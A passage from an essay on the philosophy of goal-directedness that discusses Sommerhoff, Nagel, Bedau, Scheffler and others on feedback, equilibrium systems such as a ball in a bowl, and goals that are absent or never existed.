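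Demanding more than two sets would not exclude the clay. The opposing currents can have any strength as long as they cancel out, so the clay hits that spot under an unlimited number of conditions. But the clay does nothing to offset the changes around it, whereas the rat changes its behavior when the experimenter changes the maze. A better definition has to require that a system's behavior match what its circumstances call for. Wright thinks a different objection is more conclusive. The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected that Braithwaite's test assigns too many goals to an animal that reaches none of them.

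### Sommerhoff's directive correlation

Sommerhoff defined the match between a system's response and its circumstances in terms of four things: the response, the circumstances it has to suit, a later outcome, and an earlier variable that affects both the response and the circumstances. He called the earlier variable the "coenetic variable", from the Greek word for "common", because it is their common cause.

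The response is directively correlated with the circumstances, with respect to the outcome, if two conditions hold. First, changing the prior variable within some range would change both the response and the circumstances. Second, each resulting pair of response and circumstances leads to the outcome, and no other pairing of those responses and circumstances would.

Suppose, for example, that a room at 20 degrees loses 0.2 kilowatts of heat for every degree that the outside air is colder than the room. It loses 2 kW when the temperature outside is 10 degrees, 4 kW at 0 and 6 kW at −10. The room's heater can produce 2, 4 or 6 kW, and a sensor on the outside wall controls it. The prior variable is the outdoor temperature, the circumstances are the heat loss that follows from it, the response is the heater's output, and the outcome is that the room stays at 20 degrees.

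| | Heater at 2 kW | Heater at 4 kW | Heater at 6 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heat loss of 2 kW** | steady | warms | warms |
| **Heat loss of 4 kW** | cools | steady | warms |
| **Heat loss of 6 kW** | cools | cools | steady |

Only three of the nine pairs keep the room's temperature steady, and a directively correlated heater always produces one of those three. Of the 27 ways to assign an output to each of the three heat losses, only one works in all three kinds of weather.

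A heater stuck at 4 kW will also hold the room steady when it is 0 degrees outside. Someone who looks only on such a day cannot tell this heater from the one with the sensor. The two would behave differently in other weather, so directive correlation is a fact about a range of possible cases, even when an observer sees only one.

Requiring a common cause excludes lucky matches. If a timer turned a heater up during a week that happened to get colder, every pair might be right, but the match could easily fail the next week. Requiring that other pairs fail excludes outcomes that would happen anyway. A hen pecking at a single grain has to aim at it, but if grain covered the floor, she would get some wherever she pecked. Wright's clay fails because it makes no response that varies with the air currents.

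The outdoor sensor does not measure the room's temperature, so errors in that temperature do not control the heater. Under the 1943 definition this heater is not teleological, although in ordinary weather it does what a thermostat does. Sommerhoff's definition covers both devices. Unlike a thermostat, the outdoor sensor does not make the heater respond when somebody opens a window and the room cools.

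Sommerhoff's definition also applies over very different lengths of time. The prior variable may precede the response by a fraction of a second, as when a hen sees a grain and pecks, or it may be a feature of the environment to which a species has adapted over many generations. He could therefore compare a quick movement, a learned habit and an inherited trait in the same terms.

### Nagel's scheme and the water in the blood

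Nagel acknowledged the influence of Sommerhoff and of Wiener and his colleagues. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, recalls that Nagel endorsed their approach as the most reasonable one available. Wright points out that Braithwaite and Nagel differ in emphasis. Braithwaite's account best fits the pursuit of a target, as when a cat chases a mouse, while Nagel's model was more like a furnace that keeps a house warm.

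In Tugby's account of Nagel's scheme, a system *S* in an environment *E* has, or could have, a goal state *G*. *S* has parts *A*, *B*, *C* and so on, whose states affect whether *S* is in *G*. The state variables *Ax*, *By* and *Cz* record the condition of each part, as a number or a quality, and together describe the state of *S* at a given moment.

Suppose that a system *S* is in a state *G*. A primary variation is a change in one variable that would take *S* out of *G* if the other variables kept their values. *S* is directively organized with respect to *G* if, when a primary variation occurs, its parts change so that *S* stays in *G* or moves back toward it. Nagel can treat changes in the surroundings the same way by adding an environmental variable, *Fw*.

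Nagel's standard example is the water content of the blood, which the body keeps near 90 percent. That figure fits plasma, the liquid part of the blood, better than whole blood, but the example works either way. In Bedau's description, the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles supply it. In Nagel's scheme, *S* is the system of blood, kidneys and muscles, and *G* is a water content within a narrow band around 90 percent. Two state variables are the rates at which the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it. The environmental variable covers the water the animal drinks.

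Some invented quantities show how the parts compensate. Three kilograms of plasma at 90 percent water contain 2.7 kg of water and 0.3 kg of everything else. If the animal drinks and an extra 0.3 kg of water enters the plasma, the water content rises to 3.0 kg in 3.3 kg, or about 91 percent. It would stay there if the kidneys and muscles carried on as before. But the kidneys may remove an extra 0.2 kg while the muscles release 0.1 kg less than usual, which returns the content to 90 percent. The system can return to *G* in many ways, because any combination of changes that adds up to 0.3 kg has the same effect, including the kidneys removing all of it.

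Sweating requires the opposite changes. If the plasma loses 0.6 kg of water, its water content falls to 2.1 kg in 2.4 kg, or 87.5 percent, unless the muscles release more water and the kidneys remove less. A primary variation can also begin in one of the parts. If a change within the muscles makes them release water faster, the kidneys can compensate by removing more.

The scheme requires only that the rates change in the right way, so a physiologist can establish that the body regulates its water before finding out how the kidneys detect a change or what makes them speed up.

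Nagel's scheme helps with Perry's objection that a furnace starts because the room has cooled, and would start even if somebody had disconnected the radiators. In this scheme, the directive organization belongs to the thermostat, furnace and radiators together. Disconnecting the radiators destroys it, because burning fuel no longer restores the room's temperature. Perry could still say that the furnace does not start *because* its starting will warm the room. But in Nagel's scheme, whether the system counts as goal-directed depends partly on whether starting the furnace would warm the room.

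Nagel also required orthogonality, meaning that, within limits, the values of the variables at a given moment must not determine one another. He wanted this requirement mainly to exclude things such as pendulums, which also return to a steady state after a push.

### A matter of degree

None of this settles how many variations a system must compensate for to count as goal-directed. Tugby remarks that any particular number would seem arbitrary, and Braithwaite and Nagel, like Rosenblueth and Wiener, prefer to say that goal-directedness comes in degrees. Nagel defines the scale more clearly. A system is more directively organized when it can compensate for a more inclusive range of primary variations.

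Both of the motorboats discussed earlier recover from a gust, but only the one with a regulator can regain most of the speed it loses to a barge. Its range includes all of the other boat's and more, so it is more directively organized with respect to its speed.

But this comparison works only when one range contains the other. The heater with an outdoor sensor can cope with a night at −10 degrees but not with an open window. A heater with a thermostat and a maximum output of 4 kW can cope with a slightly open window on a mild day but not with the cold night. Neither range contains the other, so Nagel's measure does not rank the two heaters. It doesn't rank the missile and the one-year-old with a spoon either, since each can deal with disturbances that would defeat the other. This seems more sensible than having to decide which has more purpose.

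How goal-directed a system is also depends on the goal in question, so it makes little sense to ask without specifying one. The heater with the outdoor sensor is well organized for keeping the room at 20 degrees in changing weather, but not organized at all for keeping the fuel bill constant.

### Goals without minds or designers

Nagel valued the system-property view partly because it applies to things without minds. In his 1977 lectures, as Okasha (2022) recounts in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, he compared it with two rivals. One was the intentional view, in which the central case of goal-directedness is an agent who consciously wants something and acts to get it. Andrew Woodfield extended this view to processes that result from an inner state analogous to wanting. Nagel objected that a tadpole's development into a frog is goal-directed, although nothing in its genetic material can usefully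 be compared to a desire.

The other rival was the biologist Ernst Mayr's program view, which holds that a process is goal-directed if an evolved program guides it toward an endpoint. Mayr's examples include a salmon's return to the stream where it hatched. He allowed that negative feedback often makes such processes more precise but denied that it was essential to them. Nagel replied that the knee jerk is programmed but not goal-directed, and Suppes explains that it lacks persistence. If someone blocks the leg's movement, the reflex does not produce a different kick instead.

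Nagel objected to the program view mainly because people cannot observe the program when they judge that a process has a goal, so their judgment must rest on something else. Okasha correctly answers that this confuses how people *recognize* goal-directed processes with what *makes* them goal-directed. The same distinction counts against Nagel's own definition, because Taylor could accept plastic and persistent behavior as evidence of a goal and still reject it as a definition.

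Defenders of the system-property view have a good reply to Taylor's argument about borrowed purposes. According to Tugby, they hold that a designer's intentions are neither necessary nor sufficient for a machine to have a particular goal. A device that came together by accident could have a goal if its parts were organized in the right way. Natural selection can explain why the kidneys and muscles came to regulate water, but that history is not part of what makes the system goal-directed today. Relying on designers would also open their view to the same charge of circularity that Taylor's appeal to desire faced.

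Investigators can also test for plasticity and persistence without knowing what a system's parts are for, using the kind of experiment that Rosenblueth and Wiener proposed. Tugby points out that this keeps Nagel's account from being circular. Nagel took a part's function to be its contribution to a goal of the system, so investigators need a way to discover the goal without first knowing the functions.

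Such tests can sometimes distinguish a goal from something that merely accompanies it. Okasha discusses Wright's example of freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day, which keeps both their light and their oxygen supply fairly constant. By moving artificial lights, an experimenter can show that the plankton respond to the light. Wright concluded that constant light is the goal, although he thought the benefit was the oxygen. Okasha doubts that oxygen is the benefit and suggests that it is more likely to be something like avoiding predators, but the method is sound because light and oxygen can vary independently. It will not help with the water tank discussed earlier if reaching a certain level and closing the valve always happen together.

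### Restating purposes without teleological terms

Nagel held that his scheme not only gives a reliable test but also lets biologists, in principle, restate teleological statements without teleological terms. For example, the statement that the kidneys removed more water in order to keep the blood at 90 percent water becomes roughly the following. Extra water entered the blood and would have raised its water content if the kidneys and muscles had carried on as before. These organs are organized so that, over a certain range of such changes, their rates change and the water content stays near 90 percent. The kidneys' faster removal of water was one of these changes in rate.

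The phrase "in order to" has disappeared, and no word for a goal has replaced it. Nagel did not conclude that biologists should stop using such phrases. As Tugby explains, Nagel thought the two kinds of statement differ in emphasis. Teleological statements focus on the end of a process and how the parts contribute to it, while mechanistic statements focus on the conditions that produce the process.

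Wright doubts that teleological and non-teleological descriptions differ only in emphasis. To say that a shark was pursuing its prey is to say more than that it was swimming behind a certain fish at a certain distance. Similarly, "the missile changed course in order to intercept its target" means more than that the missile changed course because the target did. Wright allows that a non-teleological description may fit whenever a teleological one does, but this would not show that the two mean the same.

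His examples show that a bare report of events leaves something out, but Nagel's restatement includes how the missile would have behaved in other circumstances. It would also have turned if the target had gone the other way, and it would have compensated for a gust or a current. These facts account for at least part of the additional meaning. Whether anything remains depends on whether some systems have this whole pattern of actual and possible behavior and still lack a goal.

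The restatement also depends on the choice of *G*. Nagel required the goal state to be distinctive of the system, and Tugby takes this to mean that the goal partly determines what kind of system it is. If "distinctive" means that the system exists for the sake of that state, Nagel has reintroduced teleology. If it means only that the state is characteristic of the system, many states may qualify. For example, keeping plasma at 90 percent water also keeps everything else in it at 10 percent, and the scheme does not explain why the first would be the goal and the second a by-product. These may be the same state described in two ways, but other cases will be harder to resolve.

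Suppes quotes Nagel's view that the prevalence of teleological explanations in biology does not mean that biology needs a radically different logic of inquiry from physics. Nagel also left open whether the distinction between goal-directed systems and other systems always has an objective basis. He noted that before Newton, people had regarded even the fall of bodies and the rise of smoke as goal-directed.

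## Why a ball in a bowl is hard to exclude

A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push. It gets there from any side and from any height below the rim, so its behavior is plastic. If someone nudges it again on the way down, it changes course and still ends up at the bottom, so its behavior is also persistent. The ball therefore fits Nagel's basic definition of a goal-directed system, although hardly anyone believes it has a goal.

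A damped pendulum raises the same difficulty. A gust of wind sets it swinging, friction and air resistance gradually shrink the swings, and the bob comes to rest at its lowest point. Tugby traces the pendulum example to Taylor's 1950 paper and to Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961), and the ball example to Nagel's 1977 lectures. Bedau later called such things equilibrium systems, because they tend toward a steady state, and showed that there are many of them.

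Excluding everything that settles into a steady state would also exclude the kidneys and muscles, which return the blood to a steady state and were Nagel's standard example of a system with a goal. Bedau's "equilibrium problem" is to find a condition that admits the kidneys and muscles but not the ball.

The ball is harder to exclude than Wright's lump of clay because its return varies with the push. The farther it rolls up the side of a rounded bowl, the more strongly gravity pulls it back, always toward the bottom. This looks like the match between response and circumstances that Sommerhoff had required.

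### Orthogonality and the Watt governor

Nagel answered by requiring orthogonality, a condition he took from Sommerhoff. At any moment, within limits, the variables must not fix one another's values. He illustrated this with the Watt governor, a device that regulates the speed of a steam engine. As Weinberger (2025) explains in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, the engine turns a vertical spindle that carries two weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and partly close a valve, which lets in less steam. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

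If someone disconnects the governor from the engine, the engine can run at any speed whatever the spread of the governor's arms. Nagel wrote that no known law of nature makes the spread depend on the speed in those circumstances, so the two vary together only because somebody has connected them. He thought a pendulum was different. When a bob on a one-meter string is 10 degrees from the vertical, gravity accelerates it back at about 98 degrees per second per second. The displacement determines this acceleration without a linkage that someone could disconnect.

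Nagel identified a real difference, which a method in Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952) shows. An experimenter uses the method to find out which variables in a machine affect which others. Holding the flow of steam constant, he runs an engine at various speeds and sees the spread of the governor's arms change. He then changes the spread by hand and finds that the speed stays the same. Tests on the other pairs reveal a circuit in which speed affects spread, spread affects steam, and steam affects speed. The method works because he can set each variable separately. He cannot do this with a pendulum, because its angle determines the restoring force unless he changes the pendulum itself or the strength of gravity.

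But the result depends on which variables Nagel chooses. A pendulum's state at any moment also consists of a position and a velocity, which are independent because the bob can be at 10 degrees with any speed, including zero. Each affects how the other changes, so these two form a circuit as well. Ashby describes a tilting cube with the same kind of pair, its angle and the rate at which the angle is changing. Nagel evidently had forces in mind, but he does not specify this in his general statement of the requirement.

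His requirement also depends on what people know. Suppes reports that Nagel counted variables as independent if no *known* law connects them, and regarded this as an honest admission about the state of science. Oddly, this means that a discovery in physics could show that a system had never been goal-directed, even though its behavior had not changed.

### Six attempts at a condition

Bedau asks which variables have to be independent. For each possible answer, he looks for an equilibrium system that meets the condition but plainly has no goal.

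On its simplest reading, the condition requires that at least two independent variables govern the system. Bedau grants that this excludes an ideal pendulum and a marble in a bowl. But suppose the pendulum's bob hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Gravity and length now both affect the swing, and neither determines the other. Or suppose the pendulum hangs from a balloon. Gravity weakens by about 0.03 percent per kilometer as the balloon climbs, but it does not determine the air pressure that controls the balloon's height. Both pendulums meet the condition, but hanging a pendulum from a rubber band or a balloon can hardly give it a goal.

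Most real pendulums pass the test because their air resistance, length or mass changes. Bedau suggests floating the bowl on a pond, where waves will rock it, or making the marble out of something that melts.

The temperature of the rubber band and the height of the balloon do not bring the bob back, whereas the kidneys and the muscles both help to restore the blood. A better condition might therefore require at least two independent restoring forces, but a steel bob with a magnet beneath it would still meet that condition, because gravity and magnetism both return it to the center and neither depends on the other. The condition also seems too strict, although Bedau doesn't press the point. It would exclude Nagel's own example, the Watt governor, which restores the engine's speed only by changing the flow of steam.

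Perhaps the magnet and gravity fail to qualify because they do not work together. Requiring the restoring variables to be coordinated as well as independent would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but it would also exclude the regulation of water in the blood. The kidneys and the muscles both respond to the blood's water content, but on Nagel's description neither responds to the other. If responding to the same thing counted as coordination, the pendulum would qualify again, because the pulls of gravity and the magnet both depend on the position of the bob. Bedau adds that some complicated equilibrium systems without goals would meet the coordination requirement anyway.

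Another possible requirement, closer to what Nagel said about pendulums, is that the deflecting variables, which push the system away from its goal state, be independent of the restoring variables. This excludes the rubber, balloon and magnetic pendulums, since in each the restoring force matches the displacement. But it also excludes nearly everything it should admit. For example, an animal's kidneys remove more water when it drinks more, and the animal would be ill if their response didn't depend on the disturbance.

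Andrew Woodfield, who defended the intentional view, criticized Nagel on this point, and in 1977 Nagel amended the condition to require that the variables be independent apart from the balance that the system itself brings about. The governor meets the amended condition, because the match between speed and steam comes from the way the parts fit together and disappears when someone takes them apart. Nagel added that if laws of nature had connected the governor's behavior with the engine's speed, the system would not have been goal-directed.

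Bedau replies that once the bowl has shattered, nothing returns the marble to its place, so the match between displacement and restoring force also came from the way the system was put together. This seems right, though the bowl does not have to break. Someone can lift the marble out and put it on a table, leaving both parts intact. The laws of motion determine how strongly a given slope pushes the marble back, but they do not determine the slope. A steep bowl and a shallow one push back with different force at the same distance from the center. The match therefore depends on the bowl's structure as well as on the laws, just as it depends on structure in the steam engine.

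The last condition, which Bedau takes from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, is that the causal connection between deflection and restoration must not be simple and direct. A marble in a bowl presumably fails this test, while a guided missile passes. To show that complexity is not enough, Bedau imagines an absurd pendulum. A steel bob hangs on a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet. This apparatus hangs from the bob of another pendulum, inside a chamber without gravity. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the temperature in the chamber depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

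This example is less convincing than the others. The bridge traffic changes how strongly the bob returns, but it does so wherever the bob is. It has nothing to do with the condition, which concerned the connection between being pushed aside and coming back. Making that connection indirect would require something like a camera that reads the bob's angle, a computer that calculates the correction, and a motor that applies it. With those parts, the pendulum no longer obviously belongs with the marble rather than the missile. Bedau can still deny that it has a goal, since nobody benefits from its being upright, but that objection concerns value and would apply just as well to a missile assembled by accident.

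### Does the ball contain feedback?

Bedau says, though only in a note, that theories based on feedback loops run into trouble similar to that faced by Braithwaite and Nagel, and some mathematics shows why. The ball may seem easier to exclude under Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's definition, which requires negative feedback, because a ball in a bowl does not look like a feedback device. Braithwaite and Nagel dropped this requirement, so it may seem that they created the problem.

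Let θ be a pendulum's angle from the vertical, θ′ the rate at which the angle changes, and θ″ its acceleration. Gravity is *g*, the length of the string is *L*, and *r* measures friction. For small swings,

θ″ = (*g*/*L*)(0 − θ) − *r*θ′

Now suppose that a motor turns a searchlight toward a direction *s* that somebody has set on a dial. A proportional controller drives the motor, which means that the correction is proportional to the error, as it was in the heated room. With a constant *k* for the strength of the correction,

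θ″ = *k*(*s* − θ) − *r*θ′

In both equations the first term is the error, the resting angle minus the actual angle, multiplied by a constant. The last term is friction. For a one-meter pendulum, *g*/*L* is about 9.8. If *k* is also 9.8 and the dial is at zero, the two equations are the same. Released from 10 degrees with light friction, the pendulum and the searchlight both swing back and forth about once every two seconds and gradually come to rest, so no one could tell from a record of their angles which one has a controller.

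Weinberger points out that a variable is stable only if it affects its own rate of change through a negative feedback loop, so in this sense every stable system contains negative feedback. The governor, Nagel's best example of a goal-directed machine, has a pair of arms that obey the equation of a rotating pendulum.

Replacing the brief disturbance with a steady one does not separate the two systems. If a constant wind accelerates the pendulum by 49 degrees per second per second, the pendulum comes to rest 5 degrees from the vertical, where gravity balances the wind. The searchlight would also stop 5 degrees short of its goal, although one might expect a real regulator to return to its goal despite the wind. At the correct angle the searchlight's error would be zero, so its motor would not push and the wind would move it again.

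The Watt governor has the same defect. Suppose the steam exerts 100 units of turning force when the engine runs at 60 revolutions a minute, and 10 more for every revolution below that. With a load of 100, the engine runs at 60. If connecting another loom raises the load to 120, the engine settles at 58. It cannot return to 60, because at that speed the arms would be back in their old position and the valve would let in too little steam. The governor matches the supply of steam to the load, and it needs differences in speed to do so. Weinberger points out that many discussions wrongly credit it with keeping speed constant.

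A car's cruise control does better because it uses integral control, which adds up past errors and keeps increasing the correction until the present error is gone. Requiring integral control would exclude the pendulum, but it would also exclude the governor and admit a bathtub, which few people would say has a goal. Weinberger describes a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open, in which the outflow comes to equal the inflow. Suppose 10 liters a minute come in and half a liter a minute leaves for each centimeter of depth. The water settles at 20 centimeters. If someone doubles the size of the drain, the outflow jumps to 20 liters a minute, and then the level falls until, at 10 centimeters, the outflow is exactly 10 again. The change in depth is a running total of the difference between inflow and outflow, which is what an integral controller computes.

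Engineers might object that feedback is more than a term in an equation, because a feedback device has parts that do particular jobs and a ball does not. The obvious example is a sensor, but the governor has no part that only senses. Its arms respond to the engine's speed and also move the steam valve, and the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that nothing in the device represents the speed. A weaker requirement would be that something must vary with the controlled quantity and determine the correction. The slope beneath the ball meets this requirement, since it varies with the ball's position and determines the force on it, much as the spread of the governor's arms varies with the engine's speed and determines the flow of steam.

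Requiring a separate source of energy looks more promising. The energy that returns the ball to the bottom came from the push that moved it up the side, while the steam engine's energy comes from its boiler. Ashby similarly contrasts textbook examples of equilibrium, such as a cube resting on a table, which contain a fixed amount of energy, with governors and thermostats, which have abundant free energy. This requirement is close to the 1943 distinction between passive and active behavior, and it has the same weakness. It admits the motorboat with a fixed throttle, though nothing on board regulates the boat's speed. It also admits a hurricane, which, as *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) describes, draws on rising warm, moist air and restores itself after disturbances.

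The remaining candidate is a signal, which the 1943 paper mentioned but did not explain. A signal might be a small cause that controls a larger flow of energy from elsewhere, as the governor's arms control the steam. That would exclude the ball, the pendulum and the motorboat, whose throttle never moves. This is probably the best version of the feedback requirement, but it has two problems. First, an investigator would have to look inside a system to establish that it has signals, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had said was unnecessary. Tugby cites the philosopher Justin Garson's remark that such theories took a "mechanistic" turn in order to keep out pendulums and balls. Second, the requirement would still exclude the heater with an outdoor sensor, as the 1943 definition did.

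Wiener's own definition of feedback does not clearly exclude a pendulum. The historian Otto Mayr quotes him as calling feedback a method of controlling a system by "reinserting into it the results of its past performance". A pendulum's present position results from its past motion and helps to determine what it does next, but it is hard to say whether anything *reinserts* that result. In *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, Wimsatt (1970) observed that Taylor, Scheffler and other critics had attacked the 1943 paper's behavioristic assumptions and its use of the word "teleological", but that both sides had accepted the concept of feedback on more or less intuitive grounds. This was a mistake, because without an account of what feedback is, nobody can use it to explain why a governor has a goal and a pendulum does not.

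### An observer's interest

If the governor and the ball don't differ in their mechanisms, the difference might lie in what observers care about. Engineers care about an engine's speed, but hardly anyone cares where a ball in a bowl comes to rest. On this view, a plastic and persistent system has a goal only relative to someone's interest in the state it maintains. Nagel allowed that the same system may often be classified differently, depending on the perspective of the person studying it.

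Bedau gives three reasons to reject this view. It would make the existence of goal-directed systems depend on the existence of human beings. It would also exclude most of these systems, since there are surely forms of life that nobody will ever discover, and nobody takes an interest in their goals. Finally, someone may care a great deal whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl, perhaps because he has bet on it, but his interest does not give the marble a goal.

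The bet seems to be the strongest of these cases. A defender could answer the other two by counting the interests that people *would* have if they came across a system. But someone could take an interest in any steady state, so the definition would again count every marble and pendulum as purposive.

### Accepting the ball

Another response is to accept the ball as purposeful. Rosenblueth and Wiener had already accepted a compass needle as purposeful, and Ashby did not object to treating a pendulum the same way. He remarks that a medieval scientist would have said "the pendulum seeks the centre", and this describes the behavior of a stable system without adding any metaphysics. Tugby asks why Nagel and Braithwaite did not do the same. They already held that goal-directedness comes in degrees, so they could have said that a ball in a bowl has a little of it and a homing missile much more.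 Tugby credits Babcock, McShea and Lee with later developing the idea of degrees.

McShea and Babcock defend this position as part of what they call field theory. They hold that a goal-directed thing is always inside a larger structure, a field, that guides it. Because the field is present wherever the thing wanders, it can redirect the thing after a disturbance and guide it from any starting point. A sound field from a ship guides a homing torpedo, and the Milky Way guides a dung beetle rolling its ball in a straight line away from the dung pile. In the same way, a gravitational field guides a ball to the bottom of a bowl.

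For McShea and Babcock, the ball and the beetle differ in how much structure they have. One measure of structure is depth, the number of nested levels of guidance. The ball, a uniform object in a field, has one level, whereas the beetle's navigation involves fields and guided parts at several levels within its body. The other measure is the number of such hierarchies that run side by side. The ball has only one, but the beetle also has hierarchies for avoiding obstacles, for finding dung and mates by smell, and for growth and repair.

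Nagel considered this option and rejected it. He thought that if every process that restores an equilibrium is goal-directed, the term will apply to nearly everything and so be superfluous. This worry is serious but not decisive. Everything has a temperature, and the word "temperature" is still useful because temperatures vary. The wider concept would also exclude some things. McShea and Babcock point out that a ball in flight does not return to its original path after the wind deflects it, and that an old mechanical watch that has fallen behind stays behind until someone resets it. Neither is persistent, so neither is directed toward the outcome in question.

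An example that Ashby quotes from the psychologist William McDougall helps to show what the wider concept leaves out. A billiard ball stays wherever it stops on the table, but a guinea pig taken from its hole runs back, turns toward the hole again after a push, and goes around or over any obstacle in its way. McDougall thought this behavior typical of living things, and Ashby replied that McDougall could hardly have described stability more clearly. A billiard ball in a bowl would also turn back after every push, but it would not go around an obstacle. A ridge of putty across its path can hold it halfway up the side indefinitely.

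The contrast also suggests that a scale of goal-directedness should measure the variety of disturbances a system can recover from, not their size. A boulder at the bottom of a crater can recover from a shove that would wreck any missile, but it can deal only with pushes, while the guinea pig can also deal with obstacles and blocked routes. Nagel's own measure is also based on variety, whereas McShea and Babcock's counts layers of structure. The two measures will usually agree, since a beetle needs many layers of structure to deal with the many obstacles it meets. But someone could add layers to a pendulum, each guiding the one below, without enabling it to recover from anything new, and it would be strange to conclude that this made the pendulum more goal-directed.

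Bedau would not accept any such scale, because he thinks a system with a goal differs in kind from one that merely behaves as if it had one. He also objects to admitting every equilibrium system, because a faulty system may be plastic and persistent with respect to the wrong state, and the theory will then assign it the wrong goal. By this standard, the goal of the water tank with the bent float arm is a level an inch below the line.

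A defender of the low-degree view can accept this description because it is accurate about what the tank does. It even helps the repairman, who needs to know where the water will stop. But he also needs to know that it *should* stop an inch higher, and he can't learn that by measuring the tank's plasticity or persistence.

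## Goals that are absent, unreachable or never existed

Many pursuits have no end state that anyone could measure, unlike a faulty tank, where the water stops an inch too low but at a measurable level. A cat may wait all afternoon at a hole after the mouse has moved out, and people have spent years looking for things that never existed. Besides being too broad, as the ball in a bowl suggests, definitions of goal-directedness may therefore also be too narrow.

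Against the 1943 definition, the argument runs as follows:

1. Behavior controlled by negative feedback depends on signals from the goal.
2. A thing that is absent or does not exist sends no signals.
3. Animals and people pursue such things, and their behavior is purposeful when they do.

Purposeful behavior therefore does not require feedback from the goal.

Rosenblueth and colleagues held that signals from the goal are necessary "if a goal is to be attained". From this they concluded that all purposeful behavior requires feedback, which is a stronger claim. Catching a mouse requires some information about where it is, but it doesn't follow that *trying* to catch one does.

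Tugby traces the objection to Taylor's rejoinder of 1950. It didn't apply to Taylor's own account, because he thought purpose required a desire and a belief, and a person can want something that isn't there. Israel Scheffler developed the objection in *Thoughts on teleology* (1958) and *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963), and Morton Beckner, David Hull, Douglas Ehring and Lowell Nissen later took it up.

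Philosophers of mind had long discussed a similar idea. Franz Brentano held that psychological attitudes contain their objects "intentionally". Roderick Chisholm's chapter *Intentional Inexistence* explains that attitudes such as desiring, hoping and seeking can have objects that do not exist. For example, Diogenes could have looked for an honest man even if there were none. Brentano thought that nothing merely physical has this feature. Receiving a signal is a physical relation that requires both a source and a receiver to exist, so if Brentano was right, no definition based on signals can capture seeking.

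The case of a machine makes his claim less obvious. Suppose a torpedo is designed to circle until its microphones pick up a ship, but the ship has already left, so the torpedo circles until its fuel runs out. An engineer would naturally say that it was searching, yet the 1943 definition gives no grounds for saying so, because no signal from a ship ever reached it. The missing goal-object problem therefore applies to machines as well as minds. A follower of Brentano would answer that only the people who launched the torpedo were looking for a ship, which repeats Taylor's argument from borrowed purposes.

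### The cat, the dog and the missing element

Critics often group together pursuits that fail for different reasons. The reasons matter, because a case that damages one definition may leave another untouched.

Scheffler's cat crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. If the mouse is in the garden, no signal from it corrects the cat's behavior during the wait, so the waiting is not teleological in the strict 1943 sense. It may still be purposeful, since Rosenblueth and colleagues require signals from the goal only "at some time". If the cat saw the mouse run into the hole an hour ago, its waiting resembles the frog's strike, which the sight of a fly triggers but does not correct. The definition is harder to defend if no mouse was ever involved. A kitten that has never met a mouse may crouch at a hole because a leaf rustled inside it, and then no mouse has sent a signal at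 any time.

The cat's wait is a problem for Braithwaite's definition because the cat walks away without catching a mouse, so the causal chain never attains the goal. The mouse's absence is not in itself a problem, since the definition does not mention signals. Nissen called such accounts "trial and success" theories and complained, in a passage Tugby quotes, that "no provision is made for failing to realize the goal-state".

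The complaint is a little too strong. As Scheffler describes the theory, an observer ascribes a goal after seeing the conditions under which similar behavior has occurred in the past. Other cats have caught mice at other holes, and Braithwaite could use their successes to interpret this cat's failure. If he could say which past behavior counts as similar, this would account for occasional failures, but not for goals that nobody has ever reached.

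Scheffler also described a dog that is stuck in a cave and paws at the closed door. Here the door and the ground outside both exist, and the dog can feel the door resist and perhaps smell the air coming under it. This case is a problem for Braithwaite but hardly one for Rosenblueth and colleagues, who can say that the gap between being inside and being outside controls the pawing. Their definition of feedback requires that an error control behavior, but not that the error ever disappear.

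Tugby's example of a goal-object that never existed is a chemical element that scientists search for with no hope of finding it. The search for coronium was similar. In 1869 astronomers saw a green line in the light of the sun's corona that matched no known element, and they attributed it to a new element, which they called coronium. Some chemists later looked for it in volcanic gases. Around 1940 Walter Grotrian and Bengt Edlén showed that coronium did not exist by tracing the line to iron that had lost half its electrons.

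This case is a problem for both definitions. The signals that guided the search came from iron, so if the goal is whatever sends the signals, the chemists were looking for iron, which was already easy to find. Braithwaite's definition requires more than one set of conditions that leads to the goal, but, as Tugby points out, there cannot be alternative routes to something that does not exist. Appealing to past successes does not help Braithwaite much either. Chemists had found helium on Earth after astronomers noticed an unexplained line in sunlight, so Braithwaite might say that the search for coronium was directed at finding the source of such a line. But then the search succeeded when the source turned out to be iron, and nobody thought that coronium had been found.

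A homing missile that follows a decoy is less troublesome. Tugby thinks it still seems correct to say that the missile's goal was to destroy its target. But a heat-seeking missile will follow a flare as flexibly as it follows an airplane. Its behavior fits the goal of reaching the hottest thing in view at least as well, and it achieved that goal. The idea that its goal was to hit the airplane seems to come from the people who fired it. The chemists' goal cannot be reinterpreted so easily, because they would not have accepted iron as the thing they were looking for.

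Some goals are impossible to reach. Thomas Hobbes spent years trying to construct, with ruler and compasses, a square equal in area to a given circle, which a proof in 1882 showed to be impossible. No conditions, actual or imagined, would have let his behavior reach its goal, so Braithwaite's class of such conditions is empty. Nagel's scheme also fails here, because it requires that a system be able to be in its goal state.

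### The cat and the bowl of cream

Scheffler noticed that Braithwaite could stop requiring the causal chain to reach its outcome. The cat's waiting would then be directed at catching a mouse if it would lead to a catch under a suitable range of conditions. If a mouse came out, the cat would pounce left or right depending on which way the mouse ran. These two conditions are enough for plasticity, so on this account the waiting cat has a goal.

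The cat's crouching now has too many goals. The cat would also go to a bowl of cream anywhere in the room, so there are several hypothetical conditions, each including "a bowl of cream within the cat's range", in which its present behavior leads to its drinking cream. By the same test, its crouching is directed at cream, and also at any passing bird. Tugby reports that Scheffler called this the "difficulty of multiple goals".

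A cat's goal is harder to identify from what happens when the cat fails to reach it. When a cat catches a mouse, the actual conditions lead to a mouse and not to cream, which rules out cream and most other things the cat would have gone for in other circumstances. It doesn't rule out everything, since the catch has other effects, such as filling the cat's stomach. But when the cat is at an empty hole, the conditions lead to neither mouse nor cream, and nothing that happens favors one over the other as the goal.

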